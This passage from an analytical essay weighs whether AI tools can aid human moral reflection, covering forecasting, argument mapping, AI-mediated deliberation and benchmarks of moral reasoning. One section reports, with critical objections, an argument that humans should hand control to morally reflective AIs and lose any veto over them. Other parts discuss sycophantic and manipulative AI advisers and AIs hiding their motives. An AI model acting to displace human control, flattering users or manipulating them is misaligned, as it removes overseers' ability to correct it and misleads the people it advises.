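Forecasts can still improve moral thinking. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that they could help people picture what a moral principle would lead to in practice, explain which facts lie behind a moral disagreement, and warn people which ways of deliberating are likely to go wrong. These warnings would be the most valuable for a pause, because before starting a ten-year national conversation, a government could ask whether it is likely to break down into hostile argument. So far nobody has much of a track record in forecasting such outcomes.

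However, a forecast cannot settle how the assembly should vote. Suppose a perfectly reliable system predicted that the law would spare 2,000 people a year a painful death, and that 20 people a year would choose to die because they felt they were a burden (the figures are invented). Two members could accept both figures and still vote differently, because one thinks a state must never let its laws push anyone towards death. Predicting public opinion in 2050 wouldn't settle the vote either. Someone in 1780 could have correctly predicted that Parliament would abolish slavery, but the prediction would not have been a reason to think slavery wrong.

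### Argument mapping

An argument map is a diagram of reasoning, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections branching out below it. To make one, a person or a model picks out the claims in a text, finds the conclusion, and decides what each of the other claims supports or attacks. The mapper then checks whether the stated reasons are enough to reach the conclusion and, if they aren't, adds the missing premise.

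An argument map can show a missing premise that is easy to overlook. For example, someone might argue, "It's wrong to keep a dog in a crate so small that it can't turn round. A pig suffers as much in such a crate as a dog does. So it's wrong to keep a pig in one." The argument doesn't state that the suffering is what makes it wrong to crate the dog.

- Conclusion: it is wrong to keep a pig in a crate where it can't turn round.
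  - Stated reason: it is wrong to keep a dog in one.
  - Stated reason: a pig suffers as much in the crate as a dog does.
  - Hidden premise: if two animals suffer equally from some treatment, and it is wrong to treat one of them that way, it is wrong to treat the other that way.
    - Objection: people have made companions of dogs for thousands of years and owe them something extra.
    - Objection: the farmer has a reason for the crate, cheaper pork, that the dog owner lacks.

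Hardly anyone disputes the claim about the dog, and the claim about the pig's suffering is for vets and animal scientists to settle. Almost all the moral disagreement is about the hidden premise. Somebody who eats bacon but would report a neighbour for crating a dog can reject that premise, but then she has to say what matters apart from suffering. Or she might decide that crating the dog was acceptable after all. The map only shows her that she can't consistently hold all of these beliefs.

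A mapper can fill the gap in more than one way. One example of a relevant difference would refute the hidden premise as it stands, so a cautious mapper could add "unless somebody has a good enough reason to treat them differently." That makes the premise hard to refute, but the argument stays incomplete until somebody decides whether cheap pork is a good enough reason. An AI tool that writes in one version without mentioning the other biases the discussion, and a reader who first meets the argument in the map would have no way to notice.

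Computer scientists have been automating this work for years and call it argument mining. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2017), Stab and Gurevych trained a program on about 400 student essays in which people had marked the arguments by hand. The program found claims and reasons almost as well as human annotators did, but was less good at matching reasons to claims. Language models have since become much better at reading text, but the means of checking their analysis have hardly improved. Trained annotators disagree about how an essay's arguments fit together, and there is no set of correct answers for hidden premises. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes the general difficulty of telling a conceptual clarification that really clarifies from one that is merely satisfying. A reader of the pig map, for example, could feel enlightened by either version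 of the hidden premise.

There is better evidence that mapping helps people reason, at least when they draw the maps themselves. In *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied Princeton students who spent a term-long seminar diagramming arguments from philosophical texts. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, these students improved by about 0.7 of a standard deviation more than a comparison group. If the gains followed a bell curve, the average seminar student improved more than roughly three-quarters of the comparison group. However, students chose the seminar rather than being randomly assigned to it, so they may have been keener. They also got a lot of feedback from teachers, which might help with almost any method.

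The students had to decide for themselves which reason supported what, and some of the benefit very likely came from that effort. Someone who asks an AI system for a finished map skips that effort. An AI tutor that corrects the maps people draw may therefore improve their reasoning more than one that draws the maps for them, though it would save them less time. A ready-made map of a 200-page submission could still be useful to the assembly, because no member was going to diagram it by hand.

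### Deliberation

The best-known research on AI and group discussion tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion among equals. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, usually in groups of about five, and considered questions on issues such as immigration, the minimum wage and childcare.

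Each member of a group first wrote their opinion in private. A language model read all the opinions and drafted several statements that might express the group's common view. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the group. The members then rated these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The language model revised the statement in response, and the group voted again.

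Participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and fairer. The members' views moved closer together afterwards, which did not happen in groups that exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers repeated the procedure with a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

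The procedure shortens a part of reflection that seemed hard to speed up in the assembly. If the assembly's hundred members all write for ten minutes at once and then read a page, they need less than half an hour, whereas hearing them in turn takes eight hours or more. But it saves this time by removing the conversation. Members read a statement of what the group thinks and never hear each other, so a member who would have changed her mind after an afternoon with a disabled opponent of the law won't get the chance.

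The human mediators in the experiment were participants paid to write a good statement, not professionals, so 56 per cent is a modest lead over amateurs. A more serious worry is that a group can agree on something wrong. If merchants, sailors and clergymen in Bristol had used the procedure in 1780, it might well have produced a clear and fair statement that the slave trade needed better regulation. All of them could have endorsed it, but the enslaved people, who had the strongest objection, would not have been there. The machine summarises the views it receives, so its statement depends heavily on who takes part.

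Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem about what such tools should aim for in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* Some disagreements, such as those about abortion, are between coherent moral outlooks, and there may be no principled middle. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine doesn't treat the middle as correct and takes care to include minority criticisms. They object more strongly to studies that use chatbots to make people less extreme and count movement towards the midpoint of a scale as success. Someone who shifts from 7 to 4 on immigration after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded confident, and the score would be the same in each case.

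Some tools have the more modest aim of improving discussion. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had an AI assistant suggest more considerate wording to people arguing online about gun control. Participants said the conversations went better, and their policy views hardly changed. For moral reflection, the benefit is better conditions for discussion, and the design makes it fairly clear that the assistant wasn't steering anyone to a conclusion.

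Other tools involve more people in less depth. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county took part in an online consultation about the area's future. They proposed ideas and voted on one another's, and Google's Jigsaw unit used a language model to summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them, but many concerned matters on which neighbours often agree anyway, such as healthcare, restaurants and empty shops. The consultation shows that a town can use such a tool, but because it had no control group, it provides little evidence about whether the tool helped people think better.

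### Tools at the proposal stage

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues at Oxford have built a prototype called CONSIDER for the hardest kind of moral disagreement. Its aim comes from *On Liberty*, where John Stuart Mill argued that people should engage with opposing views because those views may be true or may contain a part of the truth that the dominant view lacks. Even a false view, if seriously argued, forces people to understand their own. Without that challenge, a belief becomes what Mill called dead dogma, which people hold out of habit. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree, so CONSIDER aims to help users see clearly what they value and exactly where they disagree with the other side.

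A user picks a topic, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular act in a particular conflict was justified. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary that the user can correct. A second agent uses the summary to create an opponent with core values, commitments it will not give up, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. A third argues with the user from that standpoint and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values. At the end, other models list points of agreement and disagreement, judge how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, and show which moral considerations came up most.

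Listening and arguing are kept separate because a single chatbot that did both might gradually give in to the user, or simply argue the opposite of whatever the user had just said. Fixing the opponent's position in advance gives it a consistent view to defend.

Whether any of this works is unknown. Sixteen experts tried the prototype at a seminar in February 2026, and seven risks came out of it:

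- displacement, if people come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with each other;
- belief offloading, if users let the system form and maintain their moral beliefs for them;
- homogeneity of values, if the opponents represent only a narrow range of moral outlooks;
- techno-solutionism, the idea that a tool can fix problems that are at bottom social and political;
- an entrenchment paradox, in which hearing the other side makes people surer of their own;
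- play-to-win engagement, in which users treat the exchange as a contest;
- psychological harm, especially to users who are already vulnerable.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues partly answer some of these concerns. They present CONSIDER as preparation for conversations with people. Users must check the summary before continuing, which may slow belief offloading. The researchers call for controlled experiments, and for longer studies of whether users become more willing to talk to opponents in person.

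Displacement looks like the most serious risk for a society that is trying to reflect. Talking to CONSIDER is easy because nothing is at stake and users won't have to face their opponent at work the next morning. But if Anderson is right that people who gain from an arrangement seldom see its faults until others refuse to go along with it, an opponent they can switch off is a poor substitute for a human one. The problem with entrenchment is different. Mill would count it as a success if a user kept the same view but understood the reasons for it better. That is a real benefit, but it does little for the critic, who needs AI to help people find better answers to questions on which many of them are presumably wrong.

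In 2026 Forethought published a set of design sketches, which are short descriptions of tools that near-term AI could support. They include a coach that helps people think through a decision by asking questions, software that marks loaded or misleading language in what they read, and forecasting cheap enough to consult all the time. These are product ideas and have no users or results yet. The tournament scores above make the forecasting idea plausible, but there is no evidence yet that people make wiser decisions with such a coach.

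More broadly, Forethought says people should build such tools early and on purpose. In 2024 it argued for raising AI's capacity to understand the world relative to its capacity to build new technology. The first includes philosophy, policy and forecasting, and Forethought puts biological and AI research in the second. Raising the first is hard, partly because work on understanding often lacks the quick feedback that technology usually gives about what works. Forethought recommended projects that companies have little commercial reason to pursue and that faster computers won't make redundant, such as experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they can't easily check it.

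By 2026, Forethought believed the obstacle to building these tools was a lack of people willing to do the work. The models had been too weak two years earlier, but many useful tools could now probably run on existing ones, which affects what a pause would withhold. Building tools early could have lasting effects, because people adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that others already use. As AI takes over more of the research, Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly, and that the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones.

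An early but mediocre tool might win people's trust and then recommend itself over better rivals, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. Forethought proposes opening tools to outside inspection, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes about which one deserves trust. It also thinks that waiting would not obviously help, since some tool will come first in any case. That is a fair reply to someone who wants nobody to build anything yet, but it is less reassuring about who will build the first tool, because the organisations with the most computing power also have commercial and political interests in what people believe.

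The other danger, which Forethought calls epistemic misalignment, is that a powerful tool leads people away from the truth in ways they can't detect. The danger is smallest for forecasting, where events eventually show which forecasts were right, and largest for automated conceptual research, which includes most of moral philosophy. People are bad at judging in the moment whether a conceptual point has clarified anything, so a system trained on what they find helpful may become good at persuading them. Forethought suggests looking for training methods that give some reason to expect progress towards the truth, such as having systems improve by working against copies of themselves, but it says it has no clear picture of the solution.

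## Whether AI can do moral philosophy well enough to help

Philosophical competence is skill at questions that have no agreed method and no quick test of the answer. If an AI system forecasts what an assisted dying law will do, the citizens' assembly can wait and see whether it was right, but waiting won't settle whether the system is right to argue that the law is unjust. The critic's second premise relies heavily on AI having this competence, because the questions on which the most value may depend, such as how many people there should be, are almost entirely philosophical. If AI is bad at them, the treaty withholds little more than a good research assistant.

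### Why philosophy is hard to train and to check

AI companies have made rapid progress on tasks that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The program can run the model's code to see if it works, or compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Nobody knows how to write a program that checks answers to the question of whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

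Companies can train a model on moral questions by having human judges compare its answers and making it more likely to give the sort they prefer. This works when the judges can recognise a good answer, but bad philosophical arguments have fooled careful readers for decades. If judges give the same mark to a sound argument and a persuasive but faulty one, training will favour whichever is easier to produce. Training on published philosophy doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes people who misread Parfit as well as Parfit himself, and philosophers don't agree on who was right.

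*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) mentions two further ways training might damage philosophical skill. A model that learns to please its users may learn to agree with their weak arguments. Safety training could make a model reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, and philosophers have to question them.

They also suggest grading arguments rather than conclusions, since the right conclusions aren't known. Even without knowing for certain whether utilitarianism is true, its defenders and opponents can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of wellbeing is beside the point if someone has defended the theory only for finite worlds. If experts agree about arguments much more than about conclusions, their grades could be used to test AI, and perhaps to train it.

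### What philosophers get from AI now

Some philosophers already find AI very useful. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, had enormously boosted formal work in philosophy. He has been developing what he calls the saturation view, a theory in population ethics according to which variety is valuable in itself and further copies of the same type of life add less and less value. The chatbot let him formalise mathematical parts of the theory that would have been beyond his training.

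A crude version shows what there is to formalise. Suppose each further copy of a life counts half as much as the one before (an invented rule, much simpler than anything MacAskill would defend). A life with 2 units of wellbeing adds 2, its first copy adds 1, the next adds 0.5, and the total never exceeds 4 however many copies there are. A hundred trillion identical lives at 2 units would then be worth less than a single life at 100. That would block the argument for the enormous, barely happy population, but only if the lives are alike. Somebody still has to decide when two lives belong to the same type, because the mathematics doesn't define that.

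MacAskill's report is good evidence about the formal part of the work, where a mathematician can find mistakes by checking the working. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could have judged the idea worth pursuing. Tom Davidson also thinks that models have been fairly good at philosophy so far. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein), in *Can AI do philosophy?*, which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, ranks their answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of PhD students. All three can recognize good philosophy, so they can discard nine bad suggestions and keep the tenth. The critic wants AI to help the members of the citizens' assembly, most of whom can't do this.

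### Tests of philosophical and moral reasoning

Cooper and Oesterheld's dataset contains 951 critiques of short arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Expert raters scored each critique from 0 to 1, both overall and on criteria such as how central the point it attacked was to the argument, how well the attack succeeded and whether its claims were correct.

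One of the arguments claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since Hume have thought impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique makes the plausible but mistaken objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if Bertie ought to stay single. The problem is the second premise, which makes her an authority on what people ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and wrote a fluent explanation of its high mark.

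That was one of the model's largest mistakes, so it is not typical. To compare models fairly, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same argument. If a model ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, its loss is zero. If it reverses them, its loss is the gap between the expert's two marks, so ranking a critique the expert marked 0.2 above one marked 0.9 gives a loss of 0.7. Random marks gave an average loss of 0.173. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from late 2023, did little better at 0.158, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 0.080. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02.

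Models that are better in general were also better at judging arguments, which is encouraging for the critic. But the "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, hardly helped. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.086 with thinking and 0.090 without, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this reasoning mainly on maths and coding, and that it does not carry over to questions without checkable answers.

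The experts agreed fairly well with one another. Four of them marked the same 52 critiques, and two more marked part of the set. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a mark only for a reason and never just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less, even where the raters had opposite views about the conclusion. Three gaps stayed large. One of them came from disagreement over how compelling a particular thought experiment was, as one would expect given Anderson's doubts about imagined cases.

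One person produced about two-thirds of all the marks, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have agreed less. They also warn that models could score well by recognizing style, since the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong. Even so, on the critiques that both lead researchers marked, GPT-5's marks were further from Cooper's than Oesterheld's were, with an average error of 0.208 against 0.139 on a measure that uses all the categories. In *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark that combines 46 existing tests of skill with arguments, the hardest skill for language models was judging an argument's quality.

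Moral dilemmas need a different kind of test, because two people can reason well and decide differently. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, somebody wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a gesture of care. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning should include or avoid, and is weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical point to include. A separate AI model checks which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets.

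To check their benchmark, Chiu and colleagues had two groups of experts write strong answers to the same 30 dilemmas, arguing for opposite choices. The two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55), so the benchmark seems to reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. The leading models of 2025 fell well short on this test. Larger models did not reliably do better, and results on maths, coding and science tests did not predict the scores. The models also favoured some moral theories, especially Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty.

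Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the benchmark underrates the models because it compared two different tasks (*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*). The philosophers wrote marking criteria that listed everything a good analysis should mention, whereas the models wrote an analysis, and no sensible analysis mentions everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking criteria too. The first column below shows how much of the philosophers' content each model's criteria captured, and the second shows how its ordinary answers scored on the same 100 dilemmas.

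| Model | Content captured in its list (%) | Score of its ordinary answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' lists also included many points that the philosophers had missed. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had listed and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. They also found that 44 per cent of the criteria the philosophers wrote broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

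This is a convincing defence of the models' moral knowledge, but it is weaker evidence of philosophical skill, because the last model in the table is small enough to run on a phone and captured almost as much as the best ones. A test on which those models nearly tie can't measure much of what separates a good philosopher from an average one. Zhu and Lazar say that listing considerations shows what a model knows, but that organising them into a sound answer is a different ability, which they think needs better training. A list of considerations that nobody had thought of would still be useful to the assembly.

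Models can also go wrong when the relevant facts aren't picked out for them. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov and colleagues, compared models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, and examined whether it matters that most test dilemmas identify the morally relevant features in advance. Zhu and Lazar report that models in that study matched or beat human performance under favourable conditions. Those conditions are rare in real life, where an assembly member, for example, has to notice for herself that a patient's son keeps answering for him.

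### Wei Dai's case that philosophy will lag

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has worried about this for years. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether AI's wisdom will fall dangerously far behind its ability in coding, maths and science. He claims that AI may improve much more slowly at philosophy than at other things.

Where companies can check a model's answers, they train it to give correct ones, which makes it excellent at engineering. Elsewhere they train it on human approval, which makes it excellent at persuasion. An AI system could therefore become very good at inventing technologies and convincing people, but no better than a mediocre philosopher at judging whether its own arguments hold. People would then have to make wise decisions about new technologies faster than ever, with advice from AI systems that seem wiser than they are.

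Dai also thinks that AI could make philosophy worse. As an invented example, suppose the journals in some field receive 100 papers a month, half of them sound, and the referees can check them all. They find 50 sound papers. If AI then raises the number of papers to 10,000, of which 5 per cent are sound, there are ten times as many sound papers as before, but referees who still check only 100, picked at random, find about five. An AI that could sort the papers would fix this, but it would need the philosophical competence that AI lacks in this example.

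People might trust an incompetent AI philosopher, even though they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that kept getting its sums wrong, because mistakes in philosophy can be harder to notice. In the Aunt Dahlia example, somebody with no training in philosophy would probably have found the model's explanation convincing. And a company that discovers the problem only after spending billions on a model has good reason to sell it anyway. Dai accepts that people also struggle to check advice in other fields, such as economics. But a country can recover from a bad economic policy, while it may not be able to undo a decision to make its values permanent.

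How far AI lags also depends on what philosophy is for. If Wittgenstein was right that philosophers should clarify language and expose confusions, models are already good at a large part of the job. Dai sees philosophy more as working on confusing problems with methods nobody fully understands, and hopes people will come to understand those methods better. Like the critic, he also thinks it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy more than science.

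Bentham's Bulldog gives a more general reason to hope that AI can do moral philosophy. Evolution selected people for having children, not for having correct views about free will. It still produced creatures who can do philosophy, because general intelligence also works on philosophical questions. The same could happen when companies build very intelligent AI. He admits that it might not, because a reasoner with bad starting points can become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. He also considers whether an AI that feels nothing could ever see why pain is bad. He replies that AI will learn human intuitions about pain from human writing, and that if this isn't enough, people should build conscious AI to do moral reflection.

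The tests above partly support Dai. Models got better at judging arguments as their general ability improved, which a strict version of his view would not predict. But extra reasoning of the kind that has greatly improved AI's maths and coding barely helped them, and in Chiu and colleagues' test, ability in science and coding did little to predict moral reasoning.

### Human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, separates two questions that Dai's worry combines: whether an AI system is capable of good philosophy, and whether it is disposed to do it when people ask. Carlsmith expects the capability to arrive eventually without special effort, because a superintelligent system would know better than people do how they would extend their own ideas. He worries more about the disposition.

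Carlsmith means the way philosophers apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. They go back and forth between their judgements about particular cases and their general principles, giving up whichever seems weaker, until the two fit together. AI researchers call a similar problem out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how a system behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

Carlsmith's example is whether medical researchers may experiment on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral practice to that case. People may still care about extending it in their own way, although they couldn't say exactly what that way is. This is why he speaks of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy. If he is right, teaching AI to do ethics would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it maths. He leaves open whose culture that should be, and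 treats this as a version of the familiar question of whose values an AI system should follow.

He agrees with Dai that ethics is unusually hard to check. Someone testing an AI system on long-range forecasts can at least practise on short ones, but no event ever shows that an ethical answer is right, and a growing consensus shows only that more people have come to accept it.

Carlsmith disagrees with Dai about how much this matters now. He would first build AI systems that follow instructions and don't turn on people, then use them to work on the harder philosophical problems. An AI system doesn't need subtle philosophy to avoid the worst behaviour, such as killing people or lying about its goals, because that behaviour is wrong on any view. People also get many philosophical questions wrong every day without disaster, and an AI system that was unsure could ask. He makes an exception for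 manipulation, because people will depend on advanced systems while they work on everything else, and it may take good philosophical judgement to tell persuasion from manipulation.

This answers part of Dai's worry by showing that nobody has to finish moral philosophy before using AI safely. It supports the critic much less, because the critic's argument depends on AI making progress on the hardest questions, not just staying harmless while people work on them.

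### Advice and the artificial moral adviser

How much philosophical competence AI needs depends on what people ask of it. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would need fairly little. It starts from the user's own principles. For example, a woman might tell it that she wants to give money to charity, cares most about children, and won't support anyone who experiments on animals. The adviser collects facts about charities, checks them against her principles, and recommends a charity. It may also point out that two of her principles conflict.

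Giubilini and Savulescu modelled their adviser on the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has nothing to gain, and is calm and consistent. Firth's observer would give everybody the same verdict, whereas the adviser's advice would depend on each person's values. Giubilini and Savulescu argued that such advice would strengthen people's moral autonomy, because it would help them live by standards they had chosen and bring those standards into line with their judgements about particular cases.

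An adviser of this sort mostly has to get facts right and spot inconsistencies, which AI systems can already do fairly well. But it would be least useful for the mistakes that worry MacAskill. If Aristotle had told it that slavery is just, it would have helped him apply that belief more consistently. It might have found a contradiction in his views, but he could probably have resolved it without giving up slavery.

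*The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes AI that philosophises instead of people from AI that helps people find their bearings in their own thinking. Its author expects the second kind to have the more important practical effects. This distinction is close to the one between advice and handoff, but people can move from advice to handoff without deciding to. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects people to leave more and more of their decisions to AI over the years, as they come to trust it and because many have no strong views on the matter.

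The critic might welcome that drift. In the formula for the speed-up factor, the limit comes from the work people have to do at their own pace. In a handoff they do none of the work, so p is 1 and the limit disappears. Her largest figures, like a thousand years of reflection in five, may be possible only if AI does nearly all of the reflecting.

### Handing the decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for handing over to AI entirely. He thinks AI could be more virtuous than people, because its makers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not select for. It could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up when important decisions arrive too quickly for people. He would hand over only to AIs that change their values in response to good arguments, because an AI that simply carried out the values of the 2020s would preserve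 their errors, a prospect he finds frightening.

He compares three futures. In the optimal one, the AIs discover the correct values and use the world's resources accordingly. In the compromise one, there are no moral facts to discover, so the AIs look for an arrangement that scores well on every reasonable view. For example, if after careful thought half of humanity would accept the total view, 30 per cent a view that gives no weight to creating new people, and 20 per cent a critical-level view, the AIs would decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions. In the unguided future, humans stay in charge and follow no particular moral view. He guesses that each future is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so keeping humans in charge would lose over 99 per cent of the value of the optimal future. These are only guesses, but they explain why he thinks it is worth giving up human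 control.

He doesn't propose to do it soon. Before the handoff he wants to see six things:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding their real motives, either because they have behaved well when they could have misbehaved, or because researchers can read their motives from the inside.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find the moral truth, sometimes disagree with people, and strike professional philosophers as better than the best humans.
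- No lock-in: they keep revising their values in the light of new evidence.
- Coherence: they have steady preferences that change only for good reasons, which he thinks today's models lack.
- Intelligence: they are immensely more capable than people before they take most decisions.
- Testing: they have made smaller decisions well, such as running a company, and have then spent some time as advisers on the large ones.

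One objection is that people wouldn't accept an AI's moral answers. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, and counts this as a reason to hand decisions over to AI. He expects that if a superintelligent adviser told people that the suffering of wild animals matters enormously, most would carry on as before, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. The students in the meat-ethics experiment did a little better, cutting down on meat but not giving it up. Bentham's Bulldog compares giving humans a veto over a wiser AI to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

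This is a problem for the critic too. If people ignore good moral advice, better AI advisers won't improve human reflection very much, and premise 2 is doubtful unless she defends a handoff. But a handoff would require people who won't take an AI's advice about wild animals to agree to put it in charge. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already leave the world to future generations whose values they don't share. He also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of space, which few people think about much. That might work for distant galaxies, but it would not settle what people should do about factory farms or digital minds on Earth.

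Another objection is that a conclusion somebody else reaches may not count as our reflection, because moral reflection aims to improve one's own view. If an AI system decided the assisted dying question correctly, the assembly would have a good law, but none of its members could explain to a widow why her husband had been allowed to die. This hardly matters to a reader who cares only about what happens to the people affected, just as a patient can benefit from a drug without understanding it. But it matters a great deal to Elmore and De Simone, who don't want people to defer to AI on everything important.

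Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have reason now to do whatever they would want after more reflection, just as someone who wants a drink, but wouldn't if they knew it was poisoned, has a reason not to drink it. The example works because the drinker already wants to stay alive and is only missing a fact. It is less clear that people already want whatever they would come to value after centuries of thought, and Carlsmith's point about pigs suggests that what they would come to value depends on whose way of thinking they follow. If there are no moral facts, the AIs would have to predict where people's own reflection would end. Researchers could test such predictions by giving a hundred people a month to think and seeing what they decide, but they couldn't run that test on a civilisation.

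One objection is that nobody can yet verify AI's answers to moral questions. We can tell that Carlsen plays chess better than a beginner because he wins, but moral philosophy has no comparable measure of success. Bentham's Bulldog has two main plans for judging AI philosophers without one.

One of them, which he calls an escalating ladder, relies on the fact that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would judge a first generation of AIs on the quality of their reasoning and train them until they were somewhat better than people. Those AIs would judge a second generation, which would judge a third, and so on. In a conversation about the idea, summarised by Forethought, Moorhouse doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. Small errors could add up. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of picking out real improvement,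 and nothing corrected a mistake later, the chance of ten steps all succeeding would be only about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). The judges might also mark down answers that seemed strange to them, as Condorcet might have marked down an AI that argued for ending slavery at once, and so settle on something mediocre.

The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. People would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers about ethics. The plan works only if skill at checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it may not, since being right about morality could depend on starting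 with the right intuitions. The evidence from today's models is too mixed to settle whether it does. Chiu and colleagues found little connection between moral reasoning and ability in maths or coding, while Cooper and Oesterheld found that generally stronger models judge arguments better.

He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could ever build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and he gives no date. His conditions also require a period when AIs only advise, after they have proved reliable on smaller decisions. A handoff that met all six conditions might therefore be more than ten years away, even if nobody signs the treaty.

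## The risk that AI advisers manipulate or corrupt values

If a safe handoff is more than ten years away, people who reflect with AI before then will take its advice and draw their own conclusions. The critic counts all of this advice as help. But an adviser that can explain a good moral argument to a member of the citizens' assembly can also talk her into a bad one, so that she reaches a wrong conclusion sooner. The speed-up factor would not capture this error, because it measures only how much reflection people do.

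### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and corruption

Suppose a man who regularly eats bacon begins to wonder whether he should, asks an AI adviser, and changes his mind during the conversation. Whether the change is good depends on how it happened.

The adviser might tell him how farmers keep pigs, and he might check the facts, think about them and give up bacon. This is rational persuasion, which changes someone's view by giving them relevant reasons they can weigh for themselves.

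Or he says that he feels guilty, and the adviser replies that only a thoughtful person would ask and that he has nothing to reproach himself for. His doubts disappear, although he has learned nothing about pigs. This is sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted. It can arise without anyone planning it, because companies train models partly on users' approval and people tend to approve of answers that please them.

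Suppose a man asks an AI adviser about eating meat, and a campaign group has told the adviser to turn its users vegetarian. Everything it says is true, but it describes only the worst farms and never mentions farms where pigs live outdoors. This is manipulation, which means changing someone's view in a way that bypasses or exploits their reasoning. The man reasons well from what he hears, but the adviser exploits his assumption that it would have mentioned the better farms. A barrister also presents only one side, but everyone in court knows that and hears the other barrister too.

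Finally, the adviser might suggest in good faith that people have duties only to those who could have duties in return. Pigs couldn't, so the man may eat them. He finds this convincing, and neither he nor the adviser notices that the argument would also leave babies unprotected. If he would drop the argument as soon as somebody mentioned babies, the conversation has corrupted his values. Value corruption is a change in someone's values that they would reject after careful thought, whether or not anyone intended it.

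Corruption concerns the result, while manipulation concerns the method, so either can occur without the other. If the campaign group's adviser led the man to a view he would also have reached with all the facts, it manipulated him without corrupting his values.

### How far AI can move people's views

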